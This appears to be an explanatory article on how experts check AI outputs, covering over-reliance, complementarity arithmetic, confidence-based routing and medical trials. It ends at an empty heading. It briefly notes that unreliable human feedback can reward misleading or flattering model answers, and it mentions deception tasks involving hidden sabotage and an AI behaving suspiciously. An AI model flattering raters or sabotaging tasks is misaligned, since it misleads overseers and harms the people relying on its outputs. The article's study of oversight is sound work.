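# Expert verification of AI outputs: interfaces, deference and expert learning

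## What does an expert do when checking an AI's output?

In expert verification, an expert checks, corrects and selects AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Doctors do this when they edit a letter drafted by a language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. Programmers do it when they review generated code, and fact-checkers, scholars and mathematicians do it in their own fields. Researchers ask when checking improves the result, why experts sometimes miss errors, and whether experts' own skill grows or declines as they check more and produce less. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, partly because a reader can find errors in a drafted note by comparing it with the patient's record.

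In June and July 2025, nine eye surgeons at the Sankara Eye Hospital in India answered 144 questions that patients commonly ask about cataract surgery. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) gave them three ways of working: writing from scratch, editing a draft by the language model GPT-4o, or typing instructions for the model to revise its draft. One question was whether a needle goes into the eye during the operation. The draft began with an unqualified no. One surgeon changed this to a yes, since surgeons do use needles for some steps, and another told the model to remove the sentence.

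Both surgeons were doing **verification**, which means finding out whether an output is correct without relying on the output's own assurance. They used their knowledge of the operation, but another expert might use a source document, a test or a calculation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in much the same way, for qualified experts testing an AI's predictions against established knowledge and real-world outcomes. On its account, this requires no claims about what goes on inside the system.

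The surgeons also did **contextualisation**, which means adding facts about the case or setting that the system did not have. One surgeon explained that the right answer to a question about swimming depends on whether the patient swims in a city pool or, as rural patients do, in a borewell. They also did a great deal of **curation**, which means selecting, editing, ranking or rejecting outputs before use. Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions of redundant detail, 43 additions of missing or local information, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content and 9 rewordings. Such trimming takes time, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the same burden on an online patient portal, where errors and superfluous details in drafted replies give physicians more to edit.

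The three activities overlap. One draft told patients to eat nothing for six hours before surgery, and a surgeon objected that two hours are enough, because cataract operations usually need only a local anaesthetic. The objection is a factual correction, but it depends on a fact about the setting.

The number of edits is also not a reliable measure of how much an expert checked. When the surgeons edited directly, they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. The other 110 may have been fine, or the surgeon may have skimmed them. Some surgeons kept drafts they disagreed with. One left in the advice that a patient could take a head bath after one week, though he would say two, because the draft was "not completely wrong".

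Curation can even work against verification. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency physicians at a Seoul hospital edit AI-drafted discharge notes for 50 past cases. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed them, but the least experienced did not. Yet when independent doctors rated the notes without knowing their origin, the edited notes scored slightly lower than the raw drafts on correctness (4.38 against 4.45 out of 5) and completeness (4.23 against 4.34), though higher on conciseness. The physicians had probably cut some things that were true and useful. The gaps are small, and those in correctness and completeness were no longer significant when Song and colleagues used only each rater's first look at a case. In the full set of ratings,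 both the raw drafts and the edited notes scored higher than the physicians' handwritten notes on correctness and completeness, though the handwritten notes were more concise than the raw drafts.

Missing content is harder to catch than invented content. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, points out that the reader has to recognise what is absent to catch an omission.

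### Two uses of a verdict

In all these examples, the expert's verdict decides a case. If a surgeon approves a wrong fasting time, the harm falls on the patients who read it. But a verdict can also serve as feedback that developers use to train or evaluate a model. Song and colleagues used doctors in both roles. Before the experiment, two emergency physicians chose 592 of 2,028 past cases for tuning the model, and two physicians judged its output during tuning.

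An error in feedback can affect every later case the model handles. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on human supervision of capable AI systems, discusses this risk in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the model's behaviour. If the ratings are unreliable, training may reward answers that look good but are misleading or flattering. In evaluation, a lenient rater can make an unsafe system look ready for use.

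The two uses are also vulnerable to different kinds of error. Scattered mistakes by individual raters partly cancel out when several people rate the same item. Jain and colleagues had crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) check the facts in AI-written sentences, and found that individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6% of the time. If only one doctor signs a patient's letter, there are no other ratings to offset that doctor's mistakes. Majority voting doesn't remove mistakes that most raters share, so those mistakes enter the training data. If a hospital trained its next model on the surgeons' edited answers, every "one week" they left unchanged would train the model to answer "one week".

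Experts also disagree about what is right. Song and colleagues' three raters reached a consistency of only 0.39 on correctness, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), pairs of hospital physicians compared the same two summaries on a five-point scale. The two physicians picked the same point only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the quality they were rating, though they were usually within one point of each other. A model's score from a single expert therefore depends a good deal on that expert's taste.

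### One hundred checked cases

**Over-reliance** means following the AI when it is wrong, so that the person does worse than unaided. **Under-reliance** means rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right. Both terms describe outcomes, whereas **automation bias** is a tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). Automation bias can lead to over-reliance, but an expert can also over-rely on the AI after searching hard for evidence, if the wrong answer still seems convincing.

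**Complementarity** means that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. This is a demanding standard. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. Their median score was 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

To illustrate the rates, suppose a radiologist judges whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture. She records her own answer, sees the AI's, and then gives a final answer. Because there are only two possible answers, she is always right when she overrules a wrong AI answer, whereas an expert who rejects an error in an AI-drafted letter may replace it with another error.

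| AI's answer | Her first answer | Cases | She accepts the AI's answer | She overrules it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **All** | | **100** | **84** | **16** |

The usual measures are calculated from these counts. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the last three, which apply only to the 35 cases where her first answer differs from the AI's.

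| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her accuracy alone | (60 + 15) / 100 | 75% |
| The AI's accuracy alone | (60 + 20) / 100 | 80% |
| Assisted accuracy | (60 + 12 + 8) / 100 | 80% |
| Agreement with the AI | 84 / 100 | 84% |
| Wrong answers accepted | (7 + 5) / 20 | 60% |
| Right answers overruled | 8 / 80 | 10% |
| Switch fraction (how often she gives up her own answer for the AI's) | (12 + 7) / 35 | 54% |
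| Relative AI reliance (how often she switches when the AI is right and she is wrong) | 12 / (12 + 8) | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance (how often she holds firm when she is right and the AI is wrong) | 8 / (8 + 7) | 53% |

She does better with the AI than alone, but no better than the AI would do without her, so there is no complementarity.

She accepted twelve wrong answers from the AI, and researchers disagree about how many of them to call over-reliance. All twelve count under what Raees and Papangelis (2026) call the traditional view in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only the seven in which she had the right answer and gave it up. The narrower count fits the definition used here, since she would have been wrong anyway in the other five cases. It gives an over-reliance rate of 7 in 15, or 47%. Under-reliance can also be counted in two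 ways. She overruled the AI in 10% of the 80 cases it got right, but in 40% of the 20 cases among them where she needed its help.

A researcher can separate the seven from the five only if the expert commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 use this order. Many workplaces don't. The physicians in Song and colleagues' study, for instance, opened a record that already contained the draft. Jain and colleagues note that answering first can itself reduce over-reliance, so the standard experiment may well understate how common it is in ordinary drafting work.

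### Why agreement, trust and accuracy are poor measures of checking

If a colleague of the radiologist signs off all 100 AI answers unread, his accuracy is 80%, the same as hers. Assisted accuracy therefore doesn't show that she caught eight of the AI's errors and introduced eight of her own. If another colleague accepts all 80 right answers and overrules 16 of the 20 wrong ones, he agrees with the AI 84% of the time, as she does, but his accuracy is 96%.

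Accuracy is what matters to the patient, but it depends heavily on the AI. If the system is right 95% of the time, a radiologist who signs its outputs without reading them will also be 95% accurate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes joint accuracy as an outcome measure that bypasses over-reliance and under-reliance. The switch fraction has a different fault because it combines the radiologist's 12 rescues with her 7 losses.

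Stated trust is an even poorer guide to how well experts check. Trust is a state of mind and can differ from reliance, which is behaviour. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians edited drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. On average the physicians missed two thirds of these, and only one dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

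What experts say about their own caution is also weak evidence of how carefully they check. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* covers physicians whose software turns consultations into notes. Most described their approach as "trust but verify", but one assumed that the notes were accurate for visits in languages the physician did not speak. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI for documents at least weekly. By their own estimate, these users checked 70% of outputs line by line, and those with higher trust checked somewhat less (a correlation of −0.31). Trust is therefore related to how much people check, or at least to how much they say they check, but these figures don't show how many errors they catch. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review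 of studies with clinicians, also cautions that reliance may change while reported confidence stays the same.

The direct way to measure an expert's checking is to start from known errors and count how many remain, while also counting the correct content that the expert spoiled. Checking can remove many errors. *For the record* cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after clinicians reviewed notes made by speech recognition. The amount of editing is no substitute for these counts, because light editing can mean either that the draft was good or that the expert trusted it too readily. In a study by Small and colleagues, residents with three minutes per summary changed 31.5% of the text in AI-written hospital summaries and 44.8% in physician-written ones. The edited AI summaries were more complete but kept slightly more invented or erroneous statements, so both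 explanations probably apply.

### Assisted performance, unaided performance and learning

Everything in the 100-case example happens in one sitting. **Assisted performance** is how well a person does with the AI, and **unaided performance** is how well the same person does without it. **Learning** is a lasting gain in unaided performance. **Deskilling** is a decline in unaided performance caused by using an automated aid.

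An expert's performance with an AI system can hold steady or improve while her unassisted performance declines. A radiologist might score 80% with the system and 75% without it, then a year later still score 80% with it but only 65% without it. A hospital that tracked only her assisted results would miss the decline.

Each claim therefore needs its own measurement. To measure assisted performance, researchers have to score the final answers against the truth and compare them with those of the person alone and the AI alone. Without the comparison with the AI alone, they cannot tell whether the person's check added anything. To measure unaided performance, they have to test people without the AI. To support a claim about learning or deskilling, they have to test people unaided on fresh cases before and after a period of work, and compare them with a group that did the same work without AI,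 because people also change through practice and for other reasons.

Song and colleagues' physicians wrote notes by hand, then edited drafts for the same cases an hour later. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds, though having already seen the cases somewhat exaggerated the gain. The result is evidence about assisted speed, not about how the physicians would write by hand after a year of editing. Sánchez argues for measuring assisted and unaided performance directly, but found only one study that tested doctors' unaided detection after routine use of AI.

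Jain and colleagues found that as crowd workers got better at rating with practice, a form of help that had raised their accuracy stopped helping, and more leading forms of help became harmful. It is unclear how far such results apply to professionals.

### From crowd workers to experts

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested lay people or crowd workers, about 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI. Researchers often have to choose between a large sample of non-experts and a small sample of experts. The average study in the review had about 309 participants, while the experiments with doctors had nine surgeons, six emergency physicians and 20 primary care physicians.

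There are good reasons to expect experts to behave differently from lay people. A surgeon knows that surgeons use needles, whereas a lay person has to look it up or trust the draft. Experts are also right more often on their own, so they can lose more correct answers by deferring and can catch more of the AI's errors. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and easily beat the crowd workers, who were selected for general competence rather than skill at fact-checking. Professional fact-checkers might have narrowed or closed the gap. Experts' incentives differ as well. A doctor is accountable for a wrong note but may have only three minutes to read it.

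Wrong suggestions can still mislead experts. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures do not carry over to a working clinic, because the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. But they do suggest that when crowd workers over-rely on AI, experts may too, though not necessarily to the same degree. A finding that an interface helps crowd workers is less convincing until professionals have tried the interface on their own work.

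## When does an expert's check improve on the AI's own answer?

An expert who checks an AI's outputs will repair some wrong ones and spoil some right ones, and the check raises accuracy only if the repairs outnumber the losses. Call the AI's accuracy *a*, the probability that the expert turns a wrong output into a right one *c*, and the probability that she spoils a right one *f*. The outputs that end up right are the right ones she leaves alone plus the wrong ones she repairs:

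final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Her check changes the AI's own score, *a*, by (1 − a)c − af. This change is positive as long as *a* is below c / (c + f).

Suppose the expert corrects half of the AI's wrong outputs (c = 0.5) and spoils 5% of the right ones (f = 0.05). The result per 1,000 outputs depends on the AI's accuracy as follows.

| AI's accuracy | Wrong outputs | She repairs | She spoils | Final accuracy | Change in points |
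|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 150 | 35 | 81.5% | +11.5 |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 45 | 90.5% | +0.5 |
| 98% | 20 | 10 | 49 | 94.1% | −3.9 |

The expert's skill is the same in every row. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. With these rates, her check stops improving accuracy once the AI is right 91% of the time. If the AI were right 98% of the time and she repaired half of its wrong outputs, she could spoil no more than about 1% of the right ones without lowering accuracy. Repairing half is a generous assumption, since the primary care physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed two thirds of the errors in drafted replies.

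The radiologist in the earlier 100-case example corrected 8 of the AI's 20 wrong answers (c = 0.40) and made 8 of its 80 right answers wrong (f = 0.10). Her break-even point is therefore 80%, the same as the AI's accuracy, so her checking left overall accuracy unchanged.

The arithmetic holds for any set of cases, but *c* and *f* can vary for the same expert. If a better AI fails mainly on cases that are hard for everyone, *c* falls as *a* rises, and the check stops improving on the AI's answers at a lower *a* than the table suggests. The expert might also overrule a better AI less often, which would lower *f*. The formula also gives every error equal weight. Spoiling 49 outputs to repair 10 could still reduce total harm if each error she removes would have done at least five times as much harm as each one she introduces. The formula compares her result only with the AI alone, but complementarity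 requires the pair to beat the expert alone as well.

### What the pooled experiments found

The combination fails this test in most experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results apply directly to checking.

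Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

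Within that average, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves or the AI.

Cabrera and colleagues gave crowd workers the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, on two different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, only the share of its errors that people corrected and the share of its right answers that they changed to wrong ones can explain why one group fell below the AI and the other rose above it. The people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and the people judging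 reviews must have changed at least 5.5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

The result also depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the human-AI combination did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it did 0.19 better, though this rests on 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Editing a drafted letter is closer to open-ended creation, so these studies offer little evidence about much of the checking that professionals do. Even if the average effect is positive, editing can make a particular set of drafts worse. In Song and colleagues' study, emergency physicians' edits left discharge notes slightly less correct than the raw drafts.

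Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to the results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the same 74 papers and found tentative evidence that results were better when people learned the right answer after each case.

The pooled average is a weak guide to what would happen in a particular hospital or newsroom, because the results varied enormously and nearly all of that variation came from real differences between the experiments. A hospital may also not know in advance whether its doctors or its software would do better alone, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues could pick the better party after seeing the scores.

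*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. That may have been an improvement on earlier studies, but it doesn't show up in the larger body of work since. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, with almost no overlap in studies. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, across 420 papers. Compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, the combination did worse by 0.35, or by 0.20 when the researchers left out eight outlying experiments.

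Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis measured how the AI performed alone, so only those can show whether people improved on its performance.

Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only three such experiments and no significant result, so this finding is new, but it comes from testing many features without correcting for the number of tests. Crowd workers also gained less from AI than other participants did, which is some reason to expect larger gains among professionals. But those gains are relative to working unaided, so a professional could benefit from AI and still make the final answer less accurate than the AI's own.

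*AutoAnalysis* used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data, and its authors audited just 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent checked the decisions on which papers to include and agreed with 83% of them. The exact figures are therefore provisional, but the direction of the result is easier to believe because the 2024 analysis found the same one.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

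If a check helps only where the AI is often wrong, it makes sense to check only there. **Confidence-based routing** accepts the AI's high-confidence answers and sends the other cases to people. This lowers the *a* that the human checker faces, and so lowers the standard she has to meet.

In May 2026, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some questions required specialist knowledge or a search for facts, while others required reading a long document or judging whether someone was being deceptive. More than 420 lay people recruited online answered them. OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer.

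On the 952 questions in the main test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone. A gain that small is hard to tell from no gain, and the researchers estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting it. Jain and colleagues had done somewhat better on fact-checking alone, where combining routing and assistance raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

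The participants were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing of questions between them would have brought accuracy only to about 78%. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were, because it was similarly high for right and wrong answers. On the deception questions, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

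Xu and colleagues then showed participants the model's two leading answers, each with a brief explanation, for the 122 questions on which the model was least confident. Individual participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant.

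Since the model was right on a little over a third of these questions, about two thirds of the gain came from people adopting the model's correct answers. The display therefore mostly lowered *f* in the formula. Lowering *f* brings people closer to the AI's accuracy, but only *c* can take them past it. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right, and on tedious questions some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

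In another version, the model divided each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer those it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents and 10 points on fact searches, though the test had only 16 of the former and 20 of the latter. The method failed completely on deception, where the model divided a conversation by its surface topic, such as gardening advice, and never asked whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

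Specialists could change this result. The model was wrong more often than right on the low-confidence questions, so a checker would improve on it even if the share of wrong answers she corrected were only two thirds of the share of right answers she spoiled. Most experts could probably meet that standard in their own field. The study leaves open whether a system can find the cases where they would.

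### Mammograms and written cases

Two medical trials tested professionals, and their results seem to contradict each other. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. In Sánchez's summary of the results for 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A cut of that size means most examinations had one human reader instead of two.

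AI support increased detections without many more false alarms or more cancers surfacing between screening rounds, either of which would have meant no improvement. Radiologists with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared. Between rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women surfaced with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

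Overall accuracy would not be useful here because only about eight women in 1,000 had cancer, so a reader who declared every image clear would be right about 99% of the time. To apply the formula to screening, researchers would have to work out *c* and *f* separately for women with and without cancer.

The MASAI trial is strong evidence that AI-supported reading beats two radiologists working without AI. It had no group in which the AI worked without a radiologist, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

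The other trial, the GPT-4 experiment described earlier, did measure the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

The physicians may not have seen answers as good as the ones that scored 92%, because a chatbot's answer depends on what the user asks. *From Tool to Teammate*, the report of a later trial, notes that Goh and colleagues discussed poor prompting as an explanation for the 16-point gap. Some physicians may have seen answers that good and made them worse, but for these physicians as a group, *a* may have been well below 0.92.

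This helps reconcile the trials. Radiologists in MASAI had a fixed question, which they answer every day, and got the AI's assessment without having to write a request. Physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial had to decide what to ask, and then what to do with a long answer to an open-ended problem. Sánchez's review also finds that AI support helped with detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis, though Goh and colleagues' trial is the only one it includes on open-ended diagnosis.

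The GPT-4 result is also dated, since the model is from 2023. Later studies changed the workflow or the task more than the model. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a custom version of GPT-4 instructed to support collaboration on a diagnosis. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* studied decisions about managing patients rather than diagnosis, and randomly assigned 92 physicians to use either GPT-4 with their usual resources or those resources alone. Both studies are weak evidence about doctors checking a 2026 model.

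*Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* (Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer models that take in both images and text. Physicians diagnosed more accurately with these models than without them, but the evidence on the models alone was conflicting, so it is hard to say what the physicians contributed. If newer models do score above 92% on written cases, a physician has even fewer errors to fix and has to correct more sparingly.

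### What a less accurate expert can still add

An expert who is less accurate than the AI can still improve its answers if she makes different mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and an expert in 80. If their errors are independent, she is right in 8 of the 10 cases the AI gets wrong, so together they could reach 98%. If she is also wrong in all 10 of those cases, she can't correct any of the AI's errors.

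Reaching 98% is hard because she is also wrong in 18 of the cases that the AI gets right. When the two disagree, the AI is right 18 times out of 26, so if she overrules it every time, accuracy drops to her own 80%. To recognise the eight cases where she is right and the AI is wrong, she needs evidence beyond her own confidence, such as a test result or a source document.

Xu and colleagues found that people and the model noticed different warning signs in two of the deception tasks. In one, people caught attempts at social manipulation, while the model caught technical threats. In the other, people recognised signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model found sabotage hidden in routine operations. The participants were lay people, but the finding suggests assigning cases to the expert or the model according to the kind of error each tends to catch. This may work better than relying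 on the model's confidence.

An expert may also have the advantage of knowing something about the case that the AI was never told. The surgeon who knew that his rural patients swim in borewells did not need to be better at medicine than GPT-4 to correct its advice. Experiments with written cases largely remove this advantage because someone has already gathered and written down the relevant facts. They may therefore underestimate what a doctor adds in a clinic, though it is unclear by how much. Sánchez proposes that clinicians can draw out a patient's unstated circumstances and wishes, but calls this a hypothesis that no direct comparison has established.

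The AI's accuracy can also be lower in a particular hospital than its developer's tests suggest. Sánchez cites a sepsis model already in clinical use that scored 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When local accuracy *a* is low, experts have more errors to correct. But staff had not noticed the problem in routine use, so a hospital has to measure the system's accuracy on its own patients rather than count on case-by-case checks to reveal that it is failing.

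Accountability is a reason for expert checks that doesn't depend on accuracy. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, observe that people can improve by just following a more accurate AI, and ask why a person should then be involved at all, unless there are ethical or legal reasons. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* gives one such reason: an AI "cannot bear responsibility". A patient harmed by a wrong decision can hold an identified doctor to account, whereas responsibility for software is spread among its developers, the hospital and its users.

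This may justify requiring a doctor's signature even where her corrections lower accuracy. But it doesn't improve those corrections, and when the AI is 98% accurate, a conscientious doctor who changes whatever looks doubtful to her could do more harm than good. A hospital could require her to sign every output but let her overrule the AI only when she has evidence it lacked, such as a repeat test or something the patient told her.

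## Why do experts accept wrong outputs and overrule right ones?

An expert who accepts a wrong output may have missed the error, or she may have noticed something odd but trusted the AI over her own judgment. An expert who overrules a right output has usually trusted herself too much. Researchers have repeatedly shown that wrong advice misleads professionals, but have studied the reasons much less. Some of the usual explanations are supported by good evidence, while others are still plausible guesses.

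### How an AI's answer affects an expert's judgment

People tend to stay too close to the answer they start from, which psychologists call anchoring. It can lead a doctor to rely too much on an AI's draft if she reads it before forming her own view, or to dismiss a better suggestion if she has already settled on a diagnosis. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians' attachment to their first diagnoses might help explain why GPT-4 scored so much higher alone than physicians did with its help, but, as Sánchez points out, their trial did not test this.

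An answer also gives an expert less reason to look for other evidence. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultations, quotes the psychologist Skitka and colleagues, who argue that automated cues make people less likely to seek more information or think hard about what they already have. This can lead to errors of commission, such as acting on a wrong output, and errors of omission, such as failing to act because the system raised no alarm. The article cites a study of commission errors in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, although they could have read the heart tracing themselves. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots.

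Workload makes a thorough search less likely. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too loosely because it usually works. They found that it occurs when other tasks compete for attention. On their account, complacency is a way of dividing limited attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not remove it.

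Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found that people deferred to automation even when they had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. They define verification complexity as the mental effort of establishing whether an output is right. A physician can check whether a patient had a splint by reading one line of the record, but to check a proposed diagnosis, she may have to weigh the symptoms, test results and alternatives again, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis herself. Only six of the 40 studies came from health care, and few compared the bias statistically with a control condition.

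Fluent wording may make a wrong answer look better than it is. When a person writes a muddled sentence, it is often a sign of muddled thinking, but a language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. Sánchez considers this a plausible cause of deference but found no study that had tested it directly. In *Eclipsing Expertise*, Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026) plan to test it by giving experts the same analysis, with the same logical error, in more and less polished language. If experts miss the error more often in the polished version, the wording must be responsible.

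AI support may also increase experts' confidence without making them more accurate. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, experienced and inexperienced clinicians made the right diagnosis in 62.5% of cases when the AI was right and in 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy. It was somewhat higher with the AI than without it, although the difference just missed statistical significance.

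Shared responsibility may also weaken checking, because each party can assume that another will catch the error. Dratsch, who led the mammography experiment described below, told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that people who feel accountable for their decisions may show less automation bias. The law gives doctors a reason to check. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a right one. He also cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service (NHS) has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

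These mistakes are not all due to the software. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Experts may find it hard to judge advice from any source when they are unsure themselves.

### When is a check worth making?

An expert who skips a check is not necessarily careless. Checking takes time, and she has other uses for that time. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *d* the probability that she catches the error if there is one, and *L* the loss if it gets through. A check is worth making when

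p × d × L > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $5 of a doctor's time and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs $100 to fix. The value of a check then depends on the AI's error rate as follows.

| AI's error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 checks | Loss avoided per check | Net value per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | $8.00 | +$3.00 |
| 5% | 40 | $4.00 | −$1.00 |
| 1% | 8 | $0.80 | −$4.20 |

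The check costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 6.25%. At an error rate of 1%, an error would have to cost more than $625 to justify the check.

Skipping the check may be sensible here. If the doctor checks every output from the system with a 10% error rate, she still misses 20 of the 100 errors in every 1,000 outputs, compared with 10 errors if she checks nothing from the system with a 1% error rate. But checking can be worthwhile when an error could seriously injure someone. If an error causes a $100,000 loss, checking an output from the system with a 1% error rate avoids an average loss of $800, far more than the check costs.

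The doctor may feel only part of that loss. Suppose the patient bears most of it, and the doctor expects an error to cost her only $500 in extra work and blame. The check is then worth $4 to her, less than the $5 it costs, even though it is worth $800 overall. Shared responsibility lowers the *L* she feels. A heavy workload raises the cost of her time, and fluent wording may make *p* look smaller than it is. Checking an output that is hard to verify costs more and catches fewer errors.

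The formula leaves out the right answers that she spoils, which can outnumber her repairs when the AI is rarely wrong.

She also has to estimate *p* from experience. With a 1% error rate, there is a 61% chance that 50 drafts contain no errors. She could check all 50 carefully and reasonably conclude that her effort was wasted. If she misses an error and nobody tells her, she counts that draft as correct too, so a poor checker can come to trust the system more than a good checker does.

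Rare errors are harder to catch even when people look for them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. People seem to become less willing to report a target when they seldom find one. This habit is usually reasonable, but it is dangerous in screening because it can lead to missed cancers.

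Evans and colleagues studied cancers rather than AI errors, but a person checking a reliable AI faces a similar search. If the same effect occurs there, *d* falls along with *p*. In the example above, a fall in *d* from 80% to 60% would reduce the value of a check at a 1% error rate from 80 cents to 60 cents. One proposed remedy is to plant known errors among the cases.

This complicates the usual objection that experiments on automation bias contain far too many wrong suggestions. Experts do see more errors in these experiments than they would in practice, but the high error rate may also put them on guard, so that they catch a larger share of the errors than they normally would.

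### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

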